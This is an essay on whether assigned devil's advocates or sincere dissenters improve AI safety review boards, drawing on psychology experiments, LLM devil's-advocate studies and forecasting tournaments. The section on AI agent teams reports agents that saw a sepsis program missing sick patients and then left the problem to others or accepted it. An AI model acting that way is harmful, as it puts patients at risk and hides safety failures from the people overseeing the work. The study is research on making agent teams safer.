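A sincere objection may deserve more weight than an assigned one simply because it is evidence of what a knowledgeable person believes. Suppose, for illustration, that the review board gives a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a sincere reviewer objects to 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe. She would object to 80 of the unsafe models and 180 of the safe ones. Since 80 of her 260 objections would be correct, an objection from her should raise the board's estimate to 80/260, or about 31%.

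An assigned advocate objects to all 1,000 models because that is her job. Since 100 of them are unsafe, the fact that she objected to a model leaves the estimated chance that it is unsafe at 10%.

An assigned advocate's arguments can still change the group's estimate that a model is unsafe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and when she looks for problems, she finds a strong argument against 60% of the unsafe models and 30% of the safe ones. That would be 60 unsafe models and 270 safe ones, so finding a strong argument should raise the estimate from 10% to 60/330, or about 18%. She would find none for the other 40 unsafe models and 630 safe ones, so finding none should lower the estimate to 40/670, or about 6%.

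All of these results follow from Bayes' rule, which can be written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if unsafe ÷ chance of the evidence if safe)

| What the board observes (invented numbers) | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere reviewer objects | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 | 31% |
| Sincere reviewer does not object | 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 | 3% |
| Assigned advocate objects | 100 ÷ 100 = 1 | 10% |
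| Assigned advocate finds a strong argument | 60 ÷ 30 = 2 | 18% |
| Assigned advocate finds no strong argument | 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57 | 6% |

With these numbers, a board that hears from nobody has an expected Brier score of 0.090. Properly using the results of the advocate's search lowers it to 0.087, and using the reviewer's decision to object or not lowers it to 0.075. But an advocate who found strong arguments against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones would help the board more than the sincere reviewer does.

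The board could also misread the advocate. If it treated her automatic objection as sincere, it would estimate a 31% chance that each model was unsafe, although only 10% were. Its expected Brier score would worsen to about 0.133, so it would have done better without her. If it ignored her because she was only playing a part, it would lose the benefit of her good arguments.

Even a sincere objection may carry little information. If a reviewer sincerely objects to 95% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, her objection should raise the board's estimate of the probability that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 10.5%. This matters for AI risk because the people who judge it often know one another's general outlook. When a colleague who worries about every model objects, the board should look mainly at her reasons. An objection from someone who usually approves is much stronger evidence.

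If the advocate searched hard and found only weak arguments that the model is unsafe, the board has reason to think there were no strong ones to find, which is why its estimate can fall to 6% after hearing her. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, modeled how listeners allow for a speaker's motives. Their model predicts that a weak argument backfires only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to prefer her strongest evidence. In an experiment with a game called the Stick Contest, it explained people's judgments better than the alternatives did. A minor concern that would worry the board if a neutral colleague mentioned it might therefore reassure the board as the advocate's best argument. The same applies to a sincere critic who is trying to win the argument.

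This reasoning cannot fully explain Nemeth's second experiment. Participants knew that one of the advocates believed what she was arguing, so her view should have counted as evidence in the same way as the sincere dissenter's, and certainly for more than that of an advocate who privately agreed with the majority. Yet the results favoured the sincere dissenter over the advocate who believed her case, and showed no significant difference between the two advocates. The experiment measured the solutions people thought of, whereas the calculation concerns what they should believe, so both can be right. Still, a sincere dissenter seems to affect how people think beyond the information her opinion provides.

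### The claim that assigned dissent backfires

Nemeth concludes from the first experiment that people who face a devil's advocate seem to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along". If so, a review board that appoints one could be more confident in a bad decision than it would have been without one.

The reported result compares an advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it does not establish that an advocate backfires. Showing that would require a comparison with having no dissenter at all. Listeners might defend their position more against an advocate than against a sincere opponent and still examine it more carefully than if everyone had agreed. In many of the experiments that compare an advocate with ordinary or consensus discussion, including the business cases and the murder mystery, decisions were better with an advocate.

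The researchers also measured thoughts, and the award for pain and suffering had no correct value, so we can't tell whether the extra reasons for a low award entrenched a mistake. If the advocate's case was weak, becoming more confident could even have been the right response, as it is for the board that moves from 10% to 6%. The second experiment didn't measure accuracy either. Thinking of many solutions helps a manager with a problem to solve, but a board needs a single accurate estimate of the chance of harm.

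Later studies mostly support a milder claim. The 2002 experiment found that an advocate was less effective than real disagreement, but an advocate could still be somewhat useful. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* likewise concludes from the research to date that natural dissent improves decisions more than contrived dissent does. Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009), in *Dissent as a facilitator*, reviewed studies of dissent and concluded that the field needed more research on its effects and how organisations could best use it.

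When Nemeth first presented the thought-listing study at a conference, Dorothy Leonard, a Harvard Business School professor in the audience, admitted that she had been recommending devil's advocates to executives for years. According to Spirituality & Health, she promptly changed her teaching and her books. Leonard had good reason to become more doubtful about the technique, but one experiment on listed thoughts was weak grounds for abandoning it.

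It would not be hard to test directly whether an assigned devil's advocate backfires. Researchers could ask groups for probabilities on questions with known answers, then give some groups a sincere dissenter, some an assigned one and some neither. The advocate would have backfired if she made groups more confident when they were wrong but not when they were right. None of the experiments described here ran this test, so the backfire claim is possible but unproven. The evidence that sincere dissent is better than assigned dissent is stronger, though it comes from few laboratories and mostly concerns how people think and search for information.

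### When everyone agrees

Someone who accepts this evidence might still appoint an advocate, since nobody can order sincere dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend building groups from people with different opinions, but acknowledge that this works only if the organisation knows those opinions in advance and can still choose the members. They therefore call for substitutes for sincere dissent. A standing board, for example, cannot replace its members for each decision.

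One of the few experiments to combine sincere and assigned dissent gives little support for using a devil's advocate in a group that agrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put even more into it. For example, a company might keep funding a flawed safety system because it has already spent so much on it. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed three-person groups that agreed or disagreed, and in some of them assigned one member to play devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

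This suggests that an advocate can add something to sincere dissent. Perhaps her role makes it easier for the person who really disagrees to speak up, or keeps the others from ending the discussion early. But a chair usually wants an advocate because nobody disagrees, and this study found a benefit only when someone did. Less escalation is also not always better, since a project that has lost money may still be the best choice. The paper discusses whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

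Before appointing a devil's advocate, the chair should check whether the board really agrees. People in organisations often keep dissenting views to themselves because they fear how others will judge them or feel pressure to conform. If each member wrote down a probability before the meeting, the chair might find that the lawyer put the chance of harm at 25% while her colleagues put it at 5%. The board would then have a sincere dissenter without appointing one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also prefer groups with three different opinions to groups with a lone dissenter, partly because people find it easier to speak when the others are divided. However, sincere dissent can prolong discussions and make groups less cohesive.

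If the members really agree, they can look for a critic outside the group. The Catholic Church, which had abolished the position of devil's advocate in 1983, did this when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It invited evidence from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led the Church to scrutinize the evidence better, although nobody can know how it would have judged the case without him.

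A company could similarly invite an outside researcher who thinks its model is unsafe. She may know things the board doesn't, and her conviction may make its members think harder. But if the company chose her because she objects, the fact that she objects gives the board no new information, just as with an assigned advocate, so only her arguments should change its estimate of the risk. To judge by how much, the board would need a record of how often its critics, assigned or sincere, had made strong arguments against models that later proved safe.

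## What arguing an assigned side does to the person who argues it

People who argue an assigned side usually come to believe it a little more, often within an hour of getting the assignment. This matters to a review board because its devil's advocate probably votes too. If she spends a meeting arguing that the model is unsafe and then writes down her own probability of harm, her estimate may partly reflect her assignment. But people also judge better when they deliberately look for reasons they might be wrong, and a devil's advocate does a lot of that. The effect on her judgment seems to depend on whether she is trying to win an argument or check an estimate.

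### Debating competitions

Debating tournaments suit this question because the organisers assign sides at random, so debaters can't choose the side they already believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, on 19 motions about topics such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed, and then debated for about an hour. They answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after each debate but before they learned who had won.

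Debaters gave probabilities for factual statements that, if true, would help one side. One was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free travel area did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the other debates on the same motion, then under way in other rooms. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two tasks and made some of the donations.

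At the start of the tournament, future proposers and opponents of a motion gave the same average answers on the facts. By the end of the 15 minutes, they had moved apart:

| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After debating |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that proposers win in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

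The first donation gap was not statistically significant. The 7.9 points come only from the two online tournaments, where the gap before the debate was 6.9 points. Both sides moved about equally, so a typical debater's factual beliefs shifted by a modest three or four points. The average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

An hour of hearing the other side did not clearly bring debaters' factual beliefs closer together again. The gap shrank by 2.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of nearly 2, so the debate may have removed most of the gap or none of it. Debaters had listened, since they could think of more arguments for the other side after the debate (3.5, up from 2.8). The effect of their own politics on their factual beliefs fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. The researchers suggest that the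 debate kept reinforcing the assigned side, which for many debaters went against their own politics.

The researchers also rewarded accuracy with a lottery in which the chance of winning was one minus the Brier score, so lower scores are better. The average chances they report imply a Brier score of 0.307 for adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side to argue. Debaters scored 0.344 when the prize was €5 and 0.347 when it was €50. This suggests that arguing a side made their estimates worse and that a larger prize did not help. But the adjudicators weren't chosen at random and may simply have known more. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

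These shifts occurred partly because debaters prepared one-sidedly. On average they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they apparently failed to allow for having looked harder on that side. This imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. There is also weak evidence that believing a position helps people argue it, since debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side got slightly higher marks (p < 0.10). If belief does help, a board that praises its advocate for persuading people gives her a reason to believe her own case.

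### Lawyers and bargainers

Lawyers learn to represent a client without adopting the client's view of the facts, so they might resist this effect. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, tested lawyers and non-lawyers in ten experiments. In the first, people recruited online read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzlement. Some read, as established fact, that he had stolen $1.5 million, and others that hackers had made a charitable donation look like theft. The researchers then assigned each person to defend or prosecute him in a simple computer game, with $10 bonuses for the best players.

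Participants read about five good and five bad things Harrison had done, then said which of them reflected his true self. On average, defenders chose 3.7 good acts and 1.9 bad ones, while prosecutors chose 2.4 good and 3.4 bad.

Two of the experiments used 200 practising lawyers each. In one, the lawyers imagined that they represented either a man accused of publishing trade secrets or the company suing him. Although they never argued the case, the man's lawyers chose more of his good acts than his bad ones (3.4 and 2.4), and the company's lawyers chose more bad acts than good ones (3.2 and 2.5). In the other, lawyers could win $200 in a draw if they correctly guessed whether he had stolen the secrets. The two sides still differed, but by less than half as much. The case materials had changed too, so the smaller difference may not be due to the prize.

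Questions about a person's "true self" have no correct answer, so these answers show that the role changed opinions, but not that it made them wrong. Predictions are closer to what a review board needs. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that law students' predictions favoured their assigned side within 40 minutes. The bias did not decrease when they were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy.

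*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which two participants read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each privately predicted what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a reward for getting close. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, participants playing the motorcyclist predicted almost twice as much as those playing the driver. Each pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, and pairs whose predictions were far apart were much more likely to fail.

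A 1995 version of the experiment tested whether it matters when people learn their role. Some learned it before they read the case, while others read the case and made their predictions first, then learned their role just before negotiating (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the motorcyclist's prediction exceeded the driver's by about $25,500 more when people knew their roles from the start, an effect of 0.93 standard deviations. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, the effect was 0.39 standard deviations. The bias is probably real but smaller than the original result suggested.

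### Checking one's own estimate

An assigned advocate who privately agrees with the board has to think through the case against her own opinion, and there is good evidence that this helps, including several experiments summarised in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that telling people to "consider the opposite" eliminated biases in how they took in new information and in how they tested hypotheses. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions. Warning people about a bias, or telling them to try harder, generally did not work.

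Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people for a second estimate that deliberately went against their first, and found that the average of the two was more accurate than the first alone. The arithmetic shows why this can work even when the second estimate is poor. If the first estimate misses the truth by e₁ and the second by e₂, their average misses by

(e₁ + e₂) / 2

The average is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever e₂ lies between e₁ and −3e₁. So if the second estimate errs in the opposite direction, the average is more accurate than the first as long as the second error is less than three times the size of the first.

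Suppose the lawyer first estimates the chance of harm at 5% and the true chance is 10%. Averaging her estimate with any contrary one between 5% and 25% would make her more accurate. If her contrary estimate is 20%, the average is 12.5%, which halves her original error even though 20% is further from the true chance than 5% is. But if she argues for 20% and comes to believe it, her error doubles. If the true chance were 5%, averaging in any contrary estimate would make her less accurate.

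The debaters and the people in these experiments both had to think of arguments, but for different purposes. A debater is trying to persuade an audience and has little reason to look for flaws in her own case, while someone checking an estimate is trying to find its flaws. The studies also used different tasks, so the difference in purpose may not fully explain the difference in results.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, who gave the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students, whose grades in a negotiation class depended on the settlement. In about half of the 49 pairs, each student had to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award and negotiating. The motorcyclist's prediction exceeded the driver's by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle,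 compared with 35% of the others.

These effects are large, but the instructions may have produced some of them. The researchers told motorcyclists that judges often award less than they expect, and told drivers that judges often award more, so some students may have adjusted their predictions to follow the hint. But in the researchers' earlier work, only informing people of the bias made no difference, because they expected their opponents to be biased and thought they were immune themselves. A smaller gap also doesn't prove greater accuracy, since two people can agree on a wrong number.

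Even so, a board could easily copy this procedure. After arguing that the model is unsafe, the lawyer could list the weakest points in her argument before giving a probability.

### The standing critic

Some boards might make the same person devil's advocate every time. After a year of arguing against every release, that person might come to sincerely oppose them all and overestimate the risk.

There is little evidence on whether drift builds up like this. At the online debating tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day and found a gap about 80% as large as the one right after the debates. They could not follow the debaters for longer, and they leave the effect of a lasting role open. More experienced debaters were not more biased toward their own side. The factual gap after preparation was 10 points among debaters with less than the median experience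 and about 4 points among the more experienced. The gap in confidence was about 6 points for both groups. But these debaters had spent years arguing whichever side they drew, unlike a standing critic, who always argues the same one.

Rotating the role probably won't protect the judgment of whoever has it that day. Debaters in the tournaments drew new sides in every round, and each new assignment still shifted their beliefs. The shift also lasted through at least one later debate on an unrelated motion. Rotation might still prevent an advocate from becoming steadily more opposed, but the study had no group that always argued the same side, so it couldn't test this. Rotation also gives each advocate less experience, which is a drawback if experienced advocates really do keep a more accurate view of the facts.

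The board could instead have every member privately record a probability before anyone knows who the advocate will be. The 1995 bargaining experiment and its replication support this, since people who predicted the award before learning their role were less biased. They also settled more often, even though they knew their roles by the time they bargained, so the early prediction seems to have affected their later behavior too.

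However, writing down a number does not stop a person's view from changing. On the second day of the online tournaments, the debaters answered factual questions they had already answered before the first round, and their beliefs had still moved towards their assigned sides. The board should therefore keep the early number and use it, rather than rely on it to stop the lawyer's view from changing.

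It also needs a way to account for what she learns in the role. If she wrote 5% beforehand and says 15% after a week of looking for problems, no one can tell from the two numbers alone whether she found a serious flaw or talked herself into seeing one. A colleague who has no side to argue could read her evidence and her list of its weak points, then give a separate estimate.

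## Experiments with an AI system as the devil's advocate

A review board could give the role of devil's advocate to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model would have no vote, so the board would avoid having a voting member who comes to believe the case she was assigned to argue. In two experiments, groups with an AI advocate made better decisions. But in one, the system also gave other kinds of help, and in the other, an advocate that argued against the group's majority made no clear difference.

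### Why researchers use a language model

A person who plays devil's advocate may worry that her colleagues will reject her, and she may argue badly for a view she doesn't hold. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the job to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. A model has no friendships or promotion to lose, and it can produce objections as readily at the tenth meeting as at the first. It can also raise objections for people who are afraid to speak. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a system that lets a junior member send an objection privately to the model, which rewords it and posts it to the group as its own.

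Everyone also knows that the model has no stake in the view it argues. Group members therefore have no reason to suspect it of protecting a rival project, but they also won't admire it for its courage, which Nemeth thinks is part of what makes sincere dissent effective. A model that opposes the majority because it was instructed to is an assigned advocate in the same sense as the lawyer, so only its arguments count as evidence, even though Chiang and colleagues write that language models can present "genuine opposing viewpoints".

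### A test on a hiring task

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task. Each group chose one of three candidates for a professorship, each rated on ten matters such as teaching and publications. All members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

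The groups discussed the choice by text chat. A third of them had no help. In another third, an AI facilitator sent private messages to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help at that moment:

- a summary of the discussion
- a nudge to a member who had contributed little
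- a devil's advocate message

The score for a devil's advocate message went up when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives, and down when they already disagreed. If the highest-scoring message scored above 70, the model wrote it. If anyone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again. A devil's advocate message named the group's current favourite and gave reasons for a rival, in under 75 words.

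The facilitator learned the candidates' ratings only from the chat. But the instructions for the version that wrote to the whole group listed which member held which kind of information, such as ratings for teaching and mentorship. The chair of a review board usually doesn't know who holds the missing facts.

All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without help and in 56.5% of the groups in each AI condition. With the two AI conditions combined, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p = 0.009). However, the researchers counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI also made groups more likely to agree. The odds ratios they report for unanimity (4.11 and 4.75) imply the last two columns of this table:

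| Condition (46 groups each) | All chose the best candidate | All chose the same wrong candidate | No unanimous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private AI messages | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| AI messages to the whole group | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, 65% chose correctly without the AI, and 70% and 68% did with it. So most of the improvement came from groups agreeing more often, and slightly more groups also agreed on a wrong candidate. Perhaps the AI helped groups agree on problems they would otherwise have found too hard, in which case these percentages understate its benefit. But if a majority vote had been enough, some of the 23 groups that were divided without the AI would presumably have chosen correctly too. For a review board, unanimous support for a mistaken release could be more dangerous than a split vote that prompts another look.

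The AI also changed what people talked about. When it wrote to the whole group, members mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one person held, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. When it sent private messages, the average was 1.9, which was not significantly higher than 1.7. But these groups repeated facts that everyone already had about half as often as unaided groups did, adjusted for how much each group said and how many facts it covered.

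The experiment cannot show how much devil's advocacy contributed to these results, because the facilitator combined it with summaries and nudges. Nearly every participant with AI help received a summary, while 56% of participants in the private condition and 76% in the other condition received devil's advocate messages. Comparing groups that did and didn't receive these messages would not isolate their effect, since the system sent them mainly to groups that were agreeing quickly. Measuring that effect would require an experiment in which some groups received only devil's advocate messages.

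The summaries alone might explain much of the benefit. The instructions for writing them required a running count of each candidate's exceptional ratings, and the right answer was the candidate with the most. A board can't count favourable test results to find the chance that a model will cause harm. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which an AI facilitator led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

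The experiment also didn't test groups in which every member favours the same wrong option, which is when a chair most wants an advocate. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so most groups probably began with real disagreement. Waddell's murder mystery and Nicholson's hiring task tested human advocates more directly, with mixed results.

### Challenging a prediction or the majority

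The earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues tested devil's advocacy without summaries or nudges, on a task closer to risk assessment. Groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from a separate AI system, RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few prior crimes. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases overall but in only 48% of cases involving those defendants, no better than chance. To use it well, a group would therefore have to recognize when its predictions were unreliable.

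Some groups also had a devil's advocate that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those available in late 2026. It challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority, and it either asked critical questions only at the start or kept answering members throughout the discussion. The version that challenged RiskComp and kept answering made groups significantly better at judging when to rely on the prediction and when to override it. Neither version that challenged the majority had a significant effect.

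The advocate may have worked better against RiskComp because RiskComp gave people a definite claim to examine, and disagreeing with a machine offends nobody. A board that receives a safety assessment written partly by AI therefore has some reason to direct the advocate at the assessment instead of at the members who believe it. But the interactive advocate helped mainly with the kinds of defendants in RiskComp's training data, and less with unfamiliar ones, where RiskComp's predictions were worst. Assessing a new AI model with new abilities is more like judging the unfamiliar defendants.

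Groups with this advocate made the best decisions of any condition, yet they gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. A board that judged its advocate by how the meeting felt might dismiss one that was improving its decisions.

### Groups with unequal power

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate with 48 people in Korea, in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group made two company decisions, one about a promotion and one about a business partner. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Seniors could also decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing could cost the junior money. Each group made one decision alone and the other with an AI system that posted a counterargument about every eight messages, usually as a question.

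On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 with the AI, and satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Juniors gained the most. People did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, and the rise in their mental workload (3.93 to 4.12) was not significant either. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." One senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

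The choice had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved decisions. The higher ratings are weak evidence that it did, because satisfaction didn't match performance in the reoffending study.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested the private channel that the team had designed a year earlier. Of the paper's 24 groups, 12 used the ordinary AI advocate. These are apparently the same 12 groups as before, since the juniors' average ratings match, so they do not independently confirm the 2025 results. In the other 12 groups, juniors could also send objections for the AI to reword and post. The AI kept producing its own counterarguments so that seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior.

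The private channel made juniors feel less safe speaking up, although it was meant to make them feel safer. Their average safety rating was 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with the ordinary advocate and 3.17 with the private channel. They also felt less influential and more excluded, and several found it tiring to follow the discussion while deciding what to send the AI. They typed more, but the increase was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Across the whole experiment, about 80% of group decisions still matched what the seniors preferred.

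Many juniors said the group had overlooked the messages they sent through the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors used the channel, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is good reason to expect this problem. When a sincere objection is mixed with automatic ones, listeners can't tell that someone believes it, so they can't count that belief as evidence. If the engineer's worry about the standard tests reached the board as another message from the AI, the board could judge it only by its argument, which the board might not read carefully.

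A board that received an anonymous note would know that someone really was worried. Lee and colleagues deliberately avoided revealing this, because in a small group, just knowing that there is a dissenter can help people work out who it is. Their channel may still suit places where open dissent is severely punished. Most boards would do better to collect members' estimates before the meeting.

### An AI critic for one person

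A board might also use an AI advocate before it meets, to challenge whoever is drafting the safety assessment. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* provides the closest evidence. In its experiment, 45 design students each worked alone on a website for reporting problems such as potholes to a city. After a first draft, a third of them only reflected on their work. Another third read steps for thinking through conflicts between the people the site would affect. The rest received two rounds of objections from an AI agent, written as if by those people.

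Students with the written steps and students with the AI reported the same amount of reconsideration, 5.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.00 for those who only reflected. They also edited more of their ideas, an average of 1.60 with the steps and 1.93 with the AI, compared with 0.53 with reflection alone. The written steps seemed to make some students hesitant, and they added fewer new ideas than the students who only reflected. Rewriting an idea, rather than adding detail to it, was significantly more common with the AI than with reflection alone, but this amounted to six rewritten ideas by five people.

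The experiment did not establish that the edits made the designs better, but it suggests that a good checklist can prompt much of the reconsideration that an AI critic does, with almost no resources. The paper also warns that people may treat an idea as validated because it has survived the AI's objections. The same could happen to a safety assessment, especially if its author and the model criticizing it both lack the same facts.

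### Teams made up of AI agents

Companies also assign work to teams of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and editing files. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why such teams can act less safely than one agent alone. Their experiments compared general criticism with a named responsibility for safety, a choice human boards also face. The experiments included no people and no devil's advocate.

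In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

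Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points.

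The researchers tried many ways to close the gap. They had agents review each other's work, gave them a group chat, and told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system. None of these worked reliably. In another version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any part of it. The researchers also tried having the manager write a document that set out what safety required. Averaged across the five models, these were the gains in safety score over an ordinary team:

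| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points | 4 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 2 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 9 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 12 points |

The safety lead alone was very effective on the first task and made almost no difference on the second. Using the lead and the document together was most reliable. This combination also worked best in a separate test in which agents wrote consulting proposals and another AI model graded the ethics of the proposals.

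Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A programmer agent that had finished its own part often did not test the whole program. When an agent noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it might leave the problem to another agent or treat it as acceptable. The researchers used a Claude model to find these behaviours in the transcripts. Once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage. Even the sepsis result is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team arrangements but not the behaviours.

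A higher safety score also doesn't mean better judgment. A program could get a perfect score by treating every patient for sepsis, but it would waste a great deal of money. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their target. They therefore showed that a lead and a document can make a team about as cautious as one agent, but not how cautious the team should have been.

### Permission to criticise and responsibility for the outcome

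These results are a reason to doubt that a chair can get enough criticism by telling everyone to speak up. The researchers told each programmer to fix any safety problem they saw, and even this instruction did not reliably help. Each member of the review board could likewise assume that someone else had checked whether the standard tests covered the model's new abilities.

But assigning a critic did not reliably help either. In one version of the experiment, each programmer had its own reviewer, which was told to look for safety problems and could withhold approval. Each reviewer judged one piece of the work, while the safety lead was responsible for the whole and could repair it.

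A devil's advocate is in some ways closer to those reviewers. The lawyer's assigned duty is only to argue, so she has done her job once she has made the case against release. If she mentions that the standard tests may have missed something, nobody has to check. The board could make the engineer responsible for checking, with the authority to order another test and delay the release until the results arrive. It could still ask the lawyer to argue against the engineer's conclusion.

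People may respond differently from Claude models, and naming a lead could encourage everyone else to stop looking for problems. The weak result on the news recommender is another reason not to rely only on appointing a lead. The board could copy the more reliable arrangement by also writing down, before the tests begin, which results would stop the release.

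## Forecasting tournaments and organised disagreement about AI risk

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and gave them weeks or months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Participants argued for what they believed, so the studies tested sincere dissent rather than assigned devil's advocates. The studies are still the closest evidence on AI risk itself, because participants put a probability on catastrophe, defended it to people who disagreed, and could then revise it.

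### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts in AI or other subjects that bear on human survival, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the institute also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

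The tournament's reward for explanations improves on what most review boards offer. Participants gained nothing by persuading a colleague of something false, at least on questions the institute could later check, whereas a review board might praise its devil's advocate for any argument that wins people over.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

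Perhaps the discussion was too thin. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Other critics complained that engagement declined during the tournament and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

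### Eight weeks on one question

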